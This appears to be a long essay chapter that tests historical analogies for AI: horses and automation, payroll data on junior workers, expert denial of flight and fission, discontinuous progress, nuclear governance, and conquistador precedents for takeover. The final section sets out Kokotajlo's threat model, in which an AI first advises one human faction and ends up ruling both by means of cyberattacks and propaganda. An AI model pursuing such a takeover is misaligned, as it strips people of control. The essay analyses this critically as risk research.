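The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at about 26 million in 1915 and fell to about 3 million by 1960, as tractors, lorries and cars replaced them. Leontief exaggerated only slightly when he wrote that tractors replaced all the farm horses.

In the 1970s the British historian F. M. L. Thompson found that railways had increased the demand for horses in the nineteenth century. Trains put the long-distance stagecoaches out of business, but only horses could take passengers and goods to and from the stations, so more trains meant more cabs, carts and delivery vans. Thompson estimated that the number of horses in Britain more than doubled between the 1810s and the early 1900s, to over three million. Readers of the Old Weaver's handbill of 1812 might have expected steam to make horses redundant, because the Old Weaver pointed out that a ten-horsepower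 steam engine saved the food of ten horses.

Steam took over one part of horses' work and made the other part more valuable, and horses did well for most of a century. Then motor vehicles took over the rest. Someone in 1900 could have said of horses what Altman says of people, that they had always found new work, and the record would have supported it.

Horses are not workers in the economic sense, and the comparison predicts some things better than others. It is strongest on wages. Clark has pointed out that there was always some wage at which farmers would have kept their horses, but it eventually became too low to pay for their feed. In economic theory, people can usually find work even when machines are better at everything, because the machines are scarce and worth most elsewhere, but their pay may not cover food and rent. Unlike horses, people can learn a new trade, and customers sometimes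 want a human being, for instance to look after a parent.

The horse comparison is weaker on ownership. When a farmer replaced a horse with a tractor, the farmer kept the gain, and the horse could not own a share of the tractor. People can own machines, directly or through a pension fund, and governments can tax the owners and pay everyone else. If wages fell while output soared, how people fared would depend heavily on what they owned. Engels worried about the "propertyless millions", and a person with no assets and no claim on public money would be closest to the horse's position.

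Horses also had no say in being replaced. Workers today can vote, strike and demand new laws, whereas most Luddites could not vote. A forecast based on horses therefore leaves out the factor most likely to change the outcome. But some of workers' power depends on employers needing them, as New York found when its lamplighters went on strike in 1907. If machines could do nearly all the work, people could still vote, but strikes would no longer put pressure on employers. The comparison with horses would then be more accurate about politics too, but only because its prediction about labour had already come true.

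### When displaced workers found other work

The historical cases suggest four conditions for the lamplighter's story to repeat itself. The machine has to leave some work to people, and its cheaper output has to increase demand for that work, as railways did for cab horses. Firms have to invest their profits in things that need workers, as Allen thinks British capitalists eventually did. People need new tasks that they do better than machines, a condition Crafts finds in recent economic models of automation. People who lose their jobs have to be able to get the new ones. Bolton's handloom weavers mostly could not, or not soon enough, even while employment in the rest of the country was growing.

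The best evidence on whether this holds for AI comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment rose about 6 percent across the sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed group, with no sign of widespread job loss.

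Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The headline figure is that their employment in the exposed groups is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

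Employers made this adjustment by hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly diverged. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, so in those occupations at least, AI seems to be working like the railway.

In 1812, employers used machines to replace trained croppers and knitters with children and people who had not served an apprenticeship. In 2026, employers appear to be doing nearly the reverse, keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer people who need training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach from textbooks than at what people learn on the job. If that is right, the Luddites are a poor guide to who loses from AI.

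### Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and say they can't show how much of the gap AI caused. Critics have offered other causes. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), since exposed industries might also be the ones that suffer most when borrowing is expensive. Others blame remote work, or a weak market for graduates in general. The paper tests these by asking how far the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind those in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for each rival cause:

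| Allowing for | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three together | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after they peaked. Controlling for education halves it, and controlling for all three factors leaves a gap too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This could mean that employers lost interest in young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI does graduate work, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The same divergence appears among jobs that don't require a degree, which favours AI as an explanation. However, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

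*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) makes the strongest case that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring. It uses records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most open to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, such as software development, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Taken separately, each ranking predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires when comparing occupations two standard deviations apart. When both are included in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Lambert and Schindler's explanation is that beginners are harder to supervise from a distance and learn more slowly when they rarely see their colleagues.

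Timing also supports their case. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in jobs suited to remote work earn less than others, but found no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI (described in Temple University, 2026).

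Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's own measure, a gap of 15 points remained. The teams disagree partly because they counted different things. Lambert and Schindler studied the split between junior and senior hires up to 2025, and say their results don't rule out large effects of AI on the labour market. The payroll study counts young employees in one country and runs to mid-2026, when AI was more capable and more firms used it. Remote work and AI could also both be causes. Forked Lightning argues that remote work turned junior jobs into separate, written assignments, which were then easy to give to AI.

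Studies of actual AI use suggest smaller effects. Lambert and Schindler cite research that matched Danish surveys of AI use with official employment records and found little change in earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. That is reassuring, but two years is a short time, and the models of 2024 were less capable than those of 2026.

I think displaced workers as a group are still finding work, but beginners in office jobs are in some trouble, for reasons economists have not yet separated. The payroll data show young people's employment growing in work less exposed to AI and falling in more exposed work, but they don't show whether the same people moved from one to the other, or whether the new jobs are any good. The data are also poorly suited to finding new kinds of work, because they classify jobs using a 2010 list of occupations.

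Healthy employment totals don't rule out Leontief's forecast either. The number of American horses was still rising in 1915, seven years after Ford began selling the Model T. A better early sign would be falling employment or pay among experienced workers in occupations where AI now mostly helps them, because their position is like that of the cab horses that served railway stations. Employment among these workers is flat or rising in the data to June 2026.

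## Flight and the atomic bomb as examples of sudden breakthrough

Steam, electricity and tractors all took decades to change how people worked. Writers who think AI could transform the world within a few years, and with little warning, usually cite faster breakthroughs. In October 1903 the New York Times ridiculed flying machines, and the Wright brothers flew that December. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford ridiculed the idea of atomic power, and within a day another physicist, Leo Szilard, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. People use these examples to warn against relying on experts who say that superhuman machines are far off. They also use the atomic bomb as a model for how governments might control AI.

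### The argument from expert denial

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists who are about to build them. He says people who predict "fifty years" are mostly reporting that they can't see how to build the technology, and they would feel the same if it were two years away. A breakthrough also depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else is likely to be even more surprised.

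Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the Rutherford story in a similar way. According to The Human Journey's *Human Compatible*, a summary of his 2019 book, he concludes that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, his article based on the book, criticises a report in which AI researchers called superhuman robots probably impossible but gave no evidence. Russell also argues for preparing early, whenever AI arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take.

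The stories about denial can't show that a breakthrough is near. At most they show that an expert's denial is weak evidence that it is far away. Suppose a breakthrough has a 10 percent chance of arriving within five years. Suppose also that experts would deny it 90 percent of the time if it were further off, and 60 percent of the time if it were close. (These figures are invented.) After a denial, the chance that it will arrive within five years is

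(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 7 percent

The denial lowers the chance only from 10 to 7 percent. If experts denied close and distant breakthroughs equally often, the chance would stay at 10 percent. The Wright and Rutherford stories show that experts sometimes deny a breakthrough that is close. Working out how much a denial should change the estimate also requires knowing how often experts deny breakthroughs that are still distant, and the stories don't include those cases.

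### What people said about flying machines

The New York Times published its editorial on 9 October 1903, two days after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years* reports that the writer called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco". The writer based the forecast on birds, reasoning that one with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a wingless one ten thousand. News/Talk 1130's *The Arrogant Prediction* (2022) quotes the conclusion that mathematicians and mechanics might therefore need "from one million to ten million years". The writer gave no reason for the figures about birds, or for multiplying them by a thousand.

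The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial. It shows that a newspaper was wrong, but it is poor evidence of what experts believed, because its anonymous writer was mocking Langley, an expert who had expected to succeed. Another writer praised Langley and called the same failure one step towards solving the problem.

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known astronomers in the United States, is a better example. He thought it practically proven that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted this a few years later, just after Harry Atwood had flown between those cities in stages. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of the public's response to the Wrights, Newcomb's article of 22 October 1903 helps explain why many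 Americans dismissed reports of their flight.

Newcomb's claim made an exception for new materials and covered only long distances, so a flight of 120 feet did not refute it. He was still essentially wrong, because early aeroplanes used mostly familiar materials and petrol engines, and they were crossing countries within a few years.

Yudkowsky's most striking example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky doesn't cite a source, but Wilbur told the story himself in a speech in Paris in 1908, when he was already famous. In other accounts, he said only that powered flight would not happen in their lifetime. He probably did say something of the kind, because the brothers' glider had produced only about a third of the lift they expected from published tables that summer.

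Wilbur's forecast reflected his discouragement after a failed season, as Yudkowsky's explanation would predict. But that winter the brothers built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and got much better figures, so the forecast was out of date long before they flew.

### What the Wrights had to build on

The usual story leaves out a decade of visible progress. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 glides before he died in a crash in 1896. That year, Langley flew an unmanned, steam-powered model more than half a mile. A powered heavier-than-air machine had therefore flown seven years before the Times editorial.

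Light petrol engines, which engineers had been developing for cars, supplied the power. The Wrights' mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built them a 12-horsepower engine that weighed a little under 200 pounds. Langley's engine produced about 52 horsepower and weighed not much more, so he did not fail for lack of power.

The Wrights' main advantage was that they could control their machine. They later wrote that balance was the one problem almost every experimenter had failed to solve. They solved it by gliding. On 21 October 1903, the day before Newcomb's article appeared, they made unpowered flights of 45 to 70 seconds near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Their first powered flight that December lasted 12 seconds (San Mateo Daily Journal, 2025), and the longest that day covered 852 feet. To someone who had watched the gliders, adding an engine would have looked like a small step.

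Yudkowsky accepts that such signs existed but argues that people at the time could not tell which ones mattered. That was true of most people, but less true of Octave Chanute, an American engineer who corresponded with glider builders in several countries and had visited the Wrights' camp. The case suggests that outsiders' forecasts about an invention are weak evidence, but it doesn't show that nobody could have made a good forecast.

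### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave his talk on 11 September 1933. Newspapers reported different versions of the sentence in which he said "moonshine". The version in The Times of London was about one method, firing protons at atoms, which he called a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy. He was right, because nearly all the particles missed and experimenters put in far more energy than they got out. Yudkowsky describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from atomic fission, but fission was not discovered until 1938.

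The next day, Szilard was crossing a street near Russell Square in London when he realized that a chain reaction would keep growing if each atom struck by one neutron released two. People who retell the story say that only hours separated "impossible" from "possible."

Szilard applied for a patent on the mechanism in 1934, but he did not know of an element that would behave this way and spent years looking for one. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, to say that the patent was no longer worth maintaining. That same week, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin submitted the paper that led to the discovery of fission in uranium.

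The discovery that made Szilard's idea workable therefore came five years after the idea. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the idea. Szilard's letter is better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than Rutherford's speech, because Szilard most wanted a chain reaction and knew most about how it might work, yet he gave up on it just as fission was discovered.

Yudkowsky also cites Enrico Fermi, the physicist who led the Chicago experiment. In 1939 Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. In Szilard's account, Fermi called it a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if they might die of it. The chance is ten percent in both versions. Events with a ten percent chance should happen about one time in ten, so the success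 in Chicago doesn't show that Fermi's forecast was bad.

### The factories behind the bomb

The bomb was ready less than three years after the first chain reaction, but only because the United States built a new industry to make it. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind needed for a uranium bomb. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that made the bomb, built huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate out the uranium-235. Nobody knew which method would work best, so the project used three. One method's magnets needed so much metal that, with copper scarce, the Treasury lent the project more than 14,000 tons of silver. At Hanford, in Washington State, reactors produced plutonium for a second type of bomb.

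| | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|
| Workforce at its peak, mid-1944 | About 125,000, roughly two-thirds of them construction workers |
| Cost | About $2 billion at the time, or $20–26 billion in 2014 prices |
| Share spent on factories and fissile material | About 90 percent |
| Peak electricity demand at Oak Ridge, 1945 | About 300 megawatts, or 1 percent of average US generation |

The modern cost estimates and the spending share come from AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. The common claim in popular accounts that Oak Ridge used a seventh of the country's electricity is doubtful, because that would have required more than 4,000 megawatts.

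The Danish physicist Niels Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could make an atomic bomb without turning the United States into one huge factory. According to the physicist Edward Teller, Bohr later told him that the Americans had done just that. Bohr was right about what a bomb would require, though his remark is often retold as another failed prediction. He underestimated how far a country at war would go to build one. An expert who says today that AI cannot do something at a reasonable cost could be wrong in the same way.

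### Breakthroughs that did not arrive

Forecasters in Green and Armstrong's experiments did best when they considered several past cases, so flight and the atomic bomb should be considered alongside others. Yudkowsky admits that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was. A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter, responding to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, pointed to predictions that were too early, saying AI had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive.

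A list of hopeful predictions is easy to make:

| Prediction | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Homi Bhabha, president of a UN conference on atomic energy, expected a method for controlled fusion power within two decades | 1955 | No fusion power plant has yet supplied a grid |
| Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, expected machines to do any work a man can do within twenty years | 1965 | Nobody had built one by 1985 |
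| The US Air Force set out to build a nuclear-powered bomber | 1946 | The government cancelled it in 1961, after spending about $1 billion |
| Aircraft makers expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel | 1960s | Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, and retired them in 2003 |

Two of these failures come from aviation and three from technologies related to the bomb's physics or the aeroplane, so someone could use them to argue the opposite about the same fields. Progress in flight speed also slowed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by about 16 miles per hour a year until the mid-1950s and by 129 a year from 1956 to 1965. If the later pace had continued, the record would now be nearly 10,000 miles per hour. The official record for a crewed jet is 2,193, and it has stood since 1976.

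These cases don't excuse the experts who were too pessimistic, but they show that experts can also be too optimistic. They matter more for AI now than in 2017, when Yudkowsky was arguing with leading researchers who said that human-level AI was far away. By 2026, Sam Altman and Jack Clark were saying that the singularity had begun. Langley, who expected to fly in 1903, is relevant to their claims, as is Newcomb, who expected nobody to fly far.

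### AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps

A fairer test is to examine many technologies and count how often progress jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) does this for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. It calls a jump far above the previous trend a discontinuity, and measures its size in years of progress at the old rate. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year. If a new invention has since raised it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

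The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them of more than a century. Many of these came from patchy or irregular data, where a large departure is not surprising. They judged 14 of the large ones to be clear breaks from a well-established trend, and traced those 14 to ten events:

| Event | What it improved | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
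| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a human-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a bomb load across the Atlantic | 351 |
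| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a bomb load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends contained at least one of these clear, large jumps. But the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat the figure as something like an upper bound. On average, a trend had about a one in 1,000 chance of such a jump in any given year.

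The Wright brothers' aeroplane is not on the list. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary by the group's founder, estimates that it could reach about 30 miles per hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. Aeroplanes got faster over the next 16 years, but this did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner.

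The jump in crossing speed was therefore large, but someone who had plotted the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted it. Grace thinks the same was true of the intercontinental missile. AI could produce jumps of this kind too. If a system is useful only when it can reliably complete every step of a job, it may improve for years without replacing anyone and then become useful quite suddenly.

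Nuclear weapons were a real jump in explosive power by weight, the measure people usually have in mind. Explosives had become about four times as powerful over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Grace connects the jump with several unusual features: physicists had only recently discovered fission, the reaction needs a minimum amount of material, and governments didn't understand that a bomb was possible until it was already worth a huge investment.

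One early atomic bomb could destroy a city, but the first bombs do not appear to have been a jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while an extra bomb of the type dropped on Nagasaki cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it equalled. Spreading the cost of the whole project over the first nine bombs raises this to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

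The best objection to the study comes from a reader's comment on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post on the AI Impacts blog. The reader argues that somebody can always find a measure on which an invention looks smooth, and that the masses of uranium and its fission products would have been a better guide to the bomb than the history of explosives. Physics did show how much energy was available, and Rutherford knew that atoms held an enormous amount, but physics couldn't show when, or whether, anyone would release it. Similarly, theory may show that machines can surpass people without showing how soon.

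The post also notes that the first version of an invention is usually terrible. The first transatlantic aeroplane barely made it across, and the first laser had little practical use. The bomb was an exception. Its builders worked urgently and in secret, with material too scarce for a long series of test devices, so they solved most of the practical problems before the first explosion. If AI follows the usual pattern, people will see weak and clumsy versions of a dangerous capability before strong ones. They would have less warning if a company developed a system in secret and used it after little testing.

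AI was among the technologies in the study that advanced more smoothly. Chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when AlexNet, a program that helped start the present boom, won a major contest in 2012. Two trends are too few to support a general rule, and neither involves machines that can do AI research.

### The bomb as a model for control

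The bomb is also a precedent for what happens after a breakthrough. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, sorts them by the problem they address:

| Problem | Nuclear precedent | A lesson that researchers draw for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Secrecy in physics and plans for international control, 1939–1951 | Plans that preserve one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals |
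| International security | Mutual assured destruction | The threat of sabotage might deter a country from seeking dominance |
| Institutions and treaties | Inspections and arms control | Chips may be easier to monitor than software |
| Safety at home | Licensing and insurance of power plants | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

Critics usually say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. AI is software, private companies develop most of it, and it has many peaceful uses. Hatz replies that most works that make the comparison don't need the two to be very similar. She finds that the comparison supplies concepts for describing rivalry between countries, such as deterrence, and offers cautionary examples of failed policies. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously.

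Her reply is convincing about concepts and political imagination, but less so about warnings. A policy that failed in 1946 is a warning for AI only if the cause of its failure is present again, so drawing warnings still depends on the two cases being similar. Her selection of works also favours her conclusion. She included only those that drew lessons from the nuclear case and made recommendations, and left out those that discussed the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. Writers who thought the comparison useless were therefore less likely to be among the 43.

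### Secrecy from Szilard to the Soviet spies

After the discovery of fission, but before any atomic bomb existed, Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing results that could help Germany build one. A French team published anyway in 1939. Katja Grace, in a 2015 study that Hatz reviews, judges that his success was limited or ambiguous at best, though his efforts probably helped bring about wartime censorship and made physicists think about the uses of their work.

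In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists, who had tested impure graphite, decided against it and relied on heavy water, which was hard to obtain. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them, but the case shows that withholding a single result can sometimes slow a rival.

Spies passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Toby Ord cites this to argue against putting off work on AI safety until just before somebody builds very powerful AI. Even with security like that at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, he expects the main ideas to leak and rival teams to stay close behind, leaving the leading team little time to make its system safe.

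Even with its spies' help, the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until August 1949, four years after the Americans, because it still had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants. An AI company's ideas might leak just as easily, while rivals still lacked enough chips to use them. But someone who stole a finished model would not need to repeat the training. Ord's warning is therefore stronger for the theft of a model, which has no close nuclear equivalent, than for the theft of ideas.

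Secrecy can also damage attempts at cooperation. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argued in 2021 that it harms discussion inside governments and weakens the trust that agreements need.

### The Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the period from 1944 to 1951, when leading politicians and scientists seriously discussed international control of atomic energy. Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for such control during the war. In 1946 a group advising the US State Department proposed an international authority that would control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

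The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first, and the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing hostility between the two powers, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. In a RAND study, Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues stress that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They contrast the plan with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

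On this account, a country that leads in AI cannot expect rivals to accept rules that would preserve its lead. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on one failure with several causes, and we cannot know whether that failure would have happened without Baruch's changes. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge the problem of relying on a single case. They are on firmer ground in concluding that a frightening technology can briefly make governments consider ideas that would normally seem naive. The bomb did this after it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but AI has not yet caused a comparable shock.

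### An atomic energy agency for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency, founded within the United Nations system in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology, and its inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

Most of the researchers Hatz reviews see serious problems with copying the agency, which has often struggled to enforce its rules. Inspectors can measure uranium because it is a physical substance, while a program can be in many places at once. AI changes faster than international bodies usually do, companies do much of the work, and governments don't agree about the danger. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) also compares the two technologies' risks but warns that treaties may be too slow, since models spread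 cheaply once a developer releases them.

Supporters of inspection reply that the nuclear comparison is strongest when applied to factories. Countries could control the bomb partly because few of them could make enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants were hard to hide. Training an advanced AI model also takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make. In a 2023 study of arms control, Mauricio Baker concludes that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

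Chips don't give off radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect than nuclear material. Chip controls also do little once someone has copied a finished model, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA could therefore help detect new training runs but would be much less useful for recovering a stolen model.

Some critics object to comparing AI with nuclear war. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, calls the comparison with nuclear war "misleadingly simple". It suggests nuclear winter instead, in which soot from burning cities would cool the climate and harm would spread unpredictably through food supplies and other systems.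 Nuclear winter is a better analogy for gradual damage from AI, but not for an AI system that quickly seizes control, which some signatories fear.

### How governments use the comparison

American officials have compared AI efforts to the Manhattan Project more readily than to the Baruch Plan. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. A year later, the president signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a plan to use AI and government data to speed up scientific research, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

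The comparison with the atomic bomb supports the case for spending, since the United States built the bomb quickly by spending enough money. But the project had a clear goal, and physicists had good reason to think that the bomb would work. The comparison gives less support to the idea that winning the race would bring lasting security. The United States was the only country with the bomb for just four years, and within a decade of Hiroshima both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons.

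## Conquest and human evolution as models of meeting a stronger intelligence

Some writers on the singularity worry more about what a machine might do against people's wishes than about what people might do with it, which was the danger of the atomic bomb. They therefore look for past cases in which one party met a more capable one, and mostly use the European conquests of the sixteenth century and the evolution of humans from apes.

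In a 2010 television series, the physicist Stephen Hawking said a visit by aliens would go much like Columbus's landing in America, "which didn't turn out well for the native Americans" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Stephen Hawking aliens warning*). According to Time's *Cryptids*, he pictured the aliens as nomads who had used up their own planet and would take what they needed from ours.

Applying the remark to AI takes two further steps. Columbus arrived with his own aims, whereas developers build and train an AI system, so somebody has to show that it would want things its makers don't. Somebody also has to explain how a few boatloads of people came to rule millions, which the landing alone doesn't do.

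### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

Daniel Kokotajlo tried to supply that explanation in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He was answering people who thought that an AI starting in a laboratory with little money would need almost godlike technology to take over, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. He gave three counterexamples.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
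|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Ports around the Indian Ocean |
| Dates | 1519–1521 | From 1532, complete by 1572 | 1506–1513 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final assault | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 at the final assault | Some Inca generals and their forces | Crucial, but he gives no number |
| Epidemic | Smallpox during the war | Plague and civil war when he arrived | None |

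Kokotajlo thinks better technology was necessary but not enough. His later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, points out that Spanish guns took two minutes to reload, and that many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo also doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left.

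He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised on the Canary Islands and the African coast, while the people they attacked had never met anyone like them. Cortés and Pizarro each approached an emperor in apparent peace and then took him hostage. The thought experiment doesn't establish that the Europeans were more skilled, because local warriors would also have belonged to a city with old enemies, while the newcomers could ally with almost anybody.

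He concludes that an AI could take over without any new physical technology. Better software for drones, cyberattacks, intelligence and propaganda might be enough. The AI could begin by advising one human group in a conflict with another and end up effectively ruling both.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked convenient cases. He says he had not heard of Afonso until the morning he began writing, and went looking for a third conqueror because he expected to find one. But when someone asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Dyck (2024) describes another failure in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of recent histories. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of Cortés's war, led an expedition over the snowbound Andes, where many of his indigenous porters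 and soldiers died, only to learn that a rival Spaniard had already founded Quito. These failures don't refute Kokotajlo, who claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible, but they mean his three cases can't show how likely such conquests are.

### Who took Tenochtitlan

The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, surrendered on 13 August 1521. The historian Matthew Restall estimates in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press) that less than 1 percent of the attackers were Spaniards. Most were Nahuas, as the Aztecs were, and many had been subjects of the empire. Kokotajlo's figures give a similar share of Spaniards, between 0.5 and 1.2 percent, but he and Restall disagree about whether the war was mainly the Spaniards' or the Nahuas'.

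The siege depended on allies who could leave. In late June the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards, captured 68 more and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the allies then went home, and came back in July when the defenders were retreating. Restall shows in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native accounts described a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary.

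The Spaniards' most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had held out against the Aztec Empire for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcalans supplied food, local knowledge, a refuge and tens of thousands of warriors. They had fought the Spaniards before joining them. Their later history omits the fighting and shows villagers bringing Cortés turkeys, because the Tlaxcalans wanted to convince the Spanish king that they had always been loyal. A map by their Otomi neighbours, however, shows horsemen beheading people.

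Carballo thinks the Tlaxcalans misjudged what an alliance meant. A victorious city in Mexico usually collected taxes and left its subjects' politics and religion alone, but Spain was beginning to rule its colonies directly. The alliance still won the Tlaxcalans partial autonomy from Spain for the rest of the century, and they fought beside Spaniards in campaigns from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States.

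Some Tlaxcalans opposed the alliance before it was too late, but their rulers had a nearer enemy in the Aztecs. The general Xicotencatl ignored four orders to stop fighting the Spaniards, and gave way only after the rulers told the army not to obey him and some of his troops withdrew. Ross Hassig, a historian of Aztec warfare, writes that when Cortés's defeated men came back as refugees in 1520, Xicotencatl argued against renewing the alliance, and the rulers overruled him again.

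### Disease and the length of the conquest

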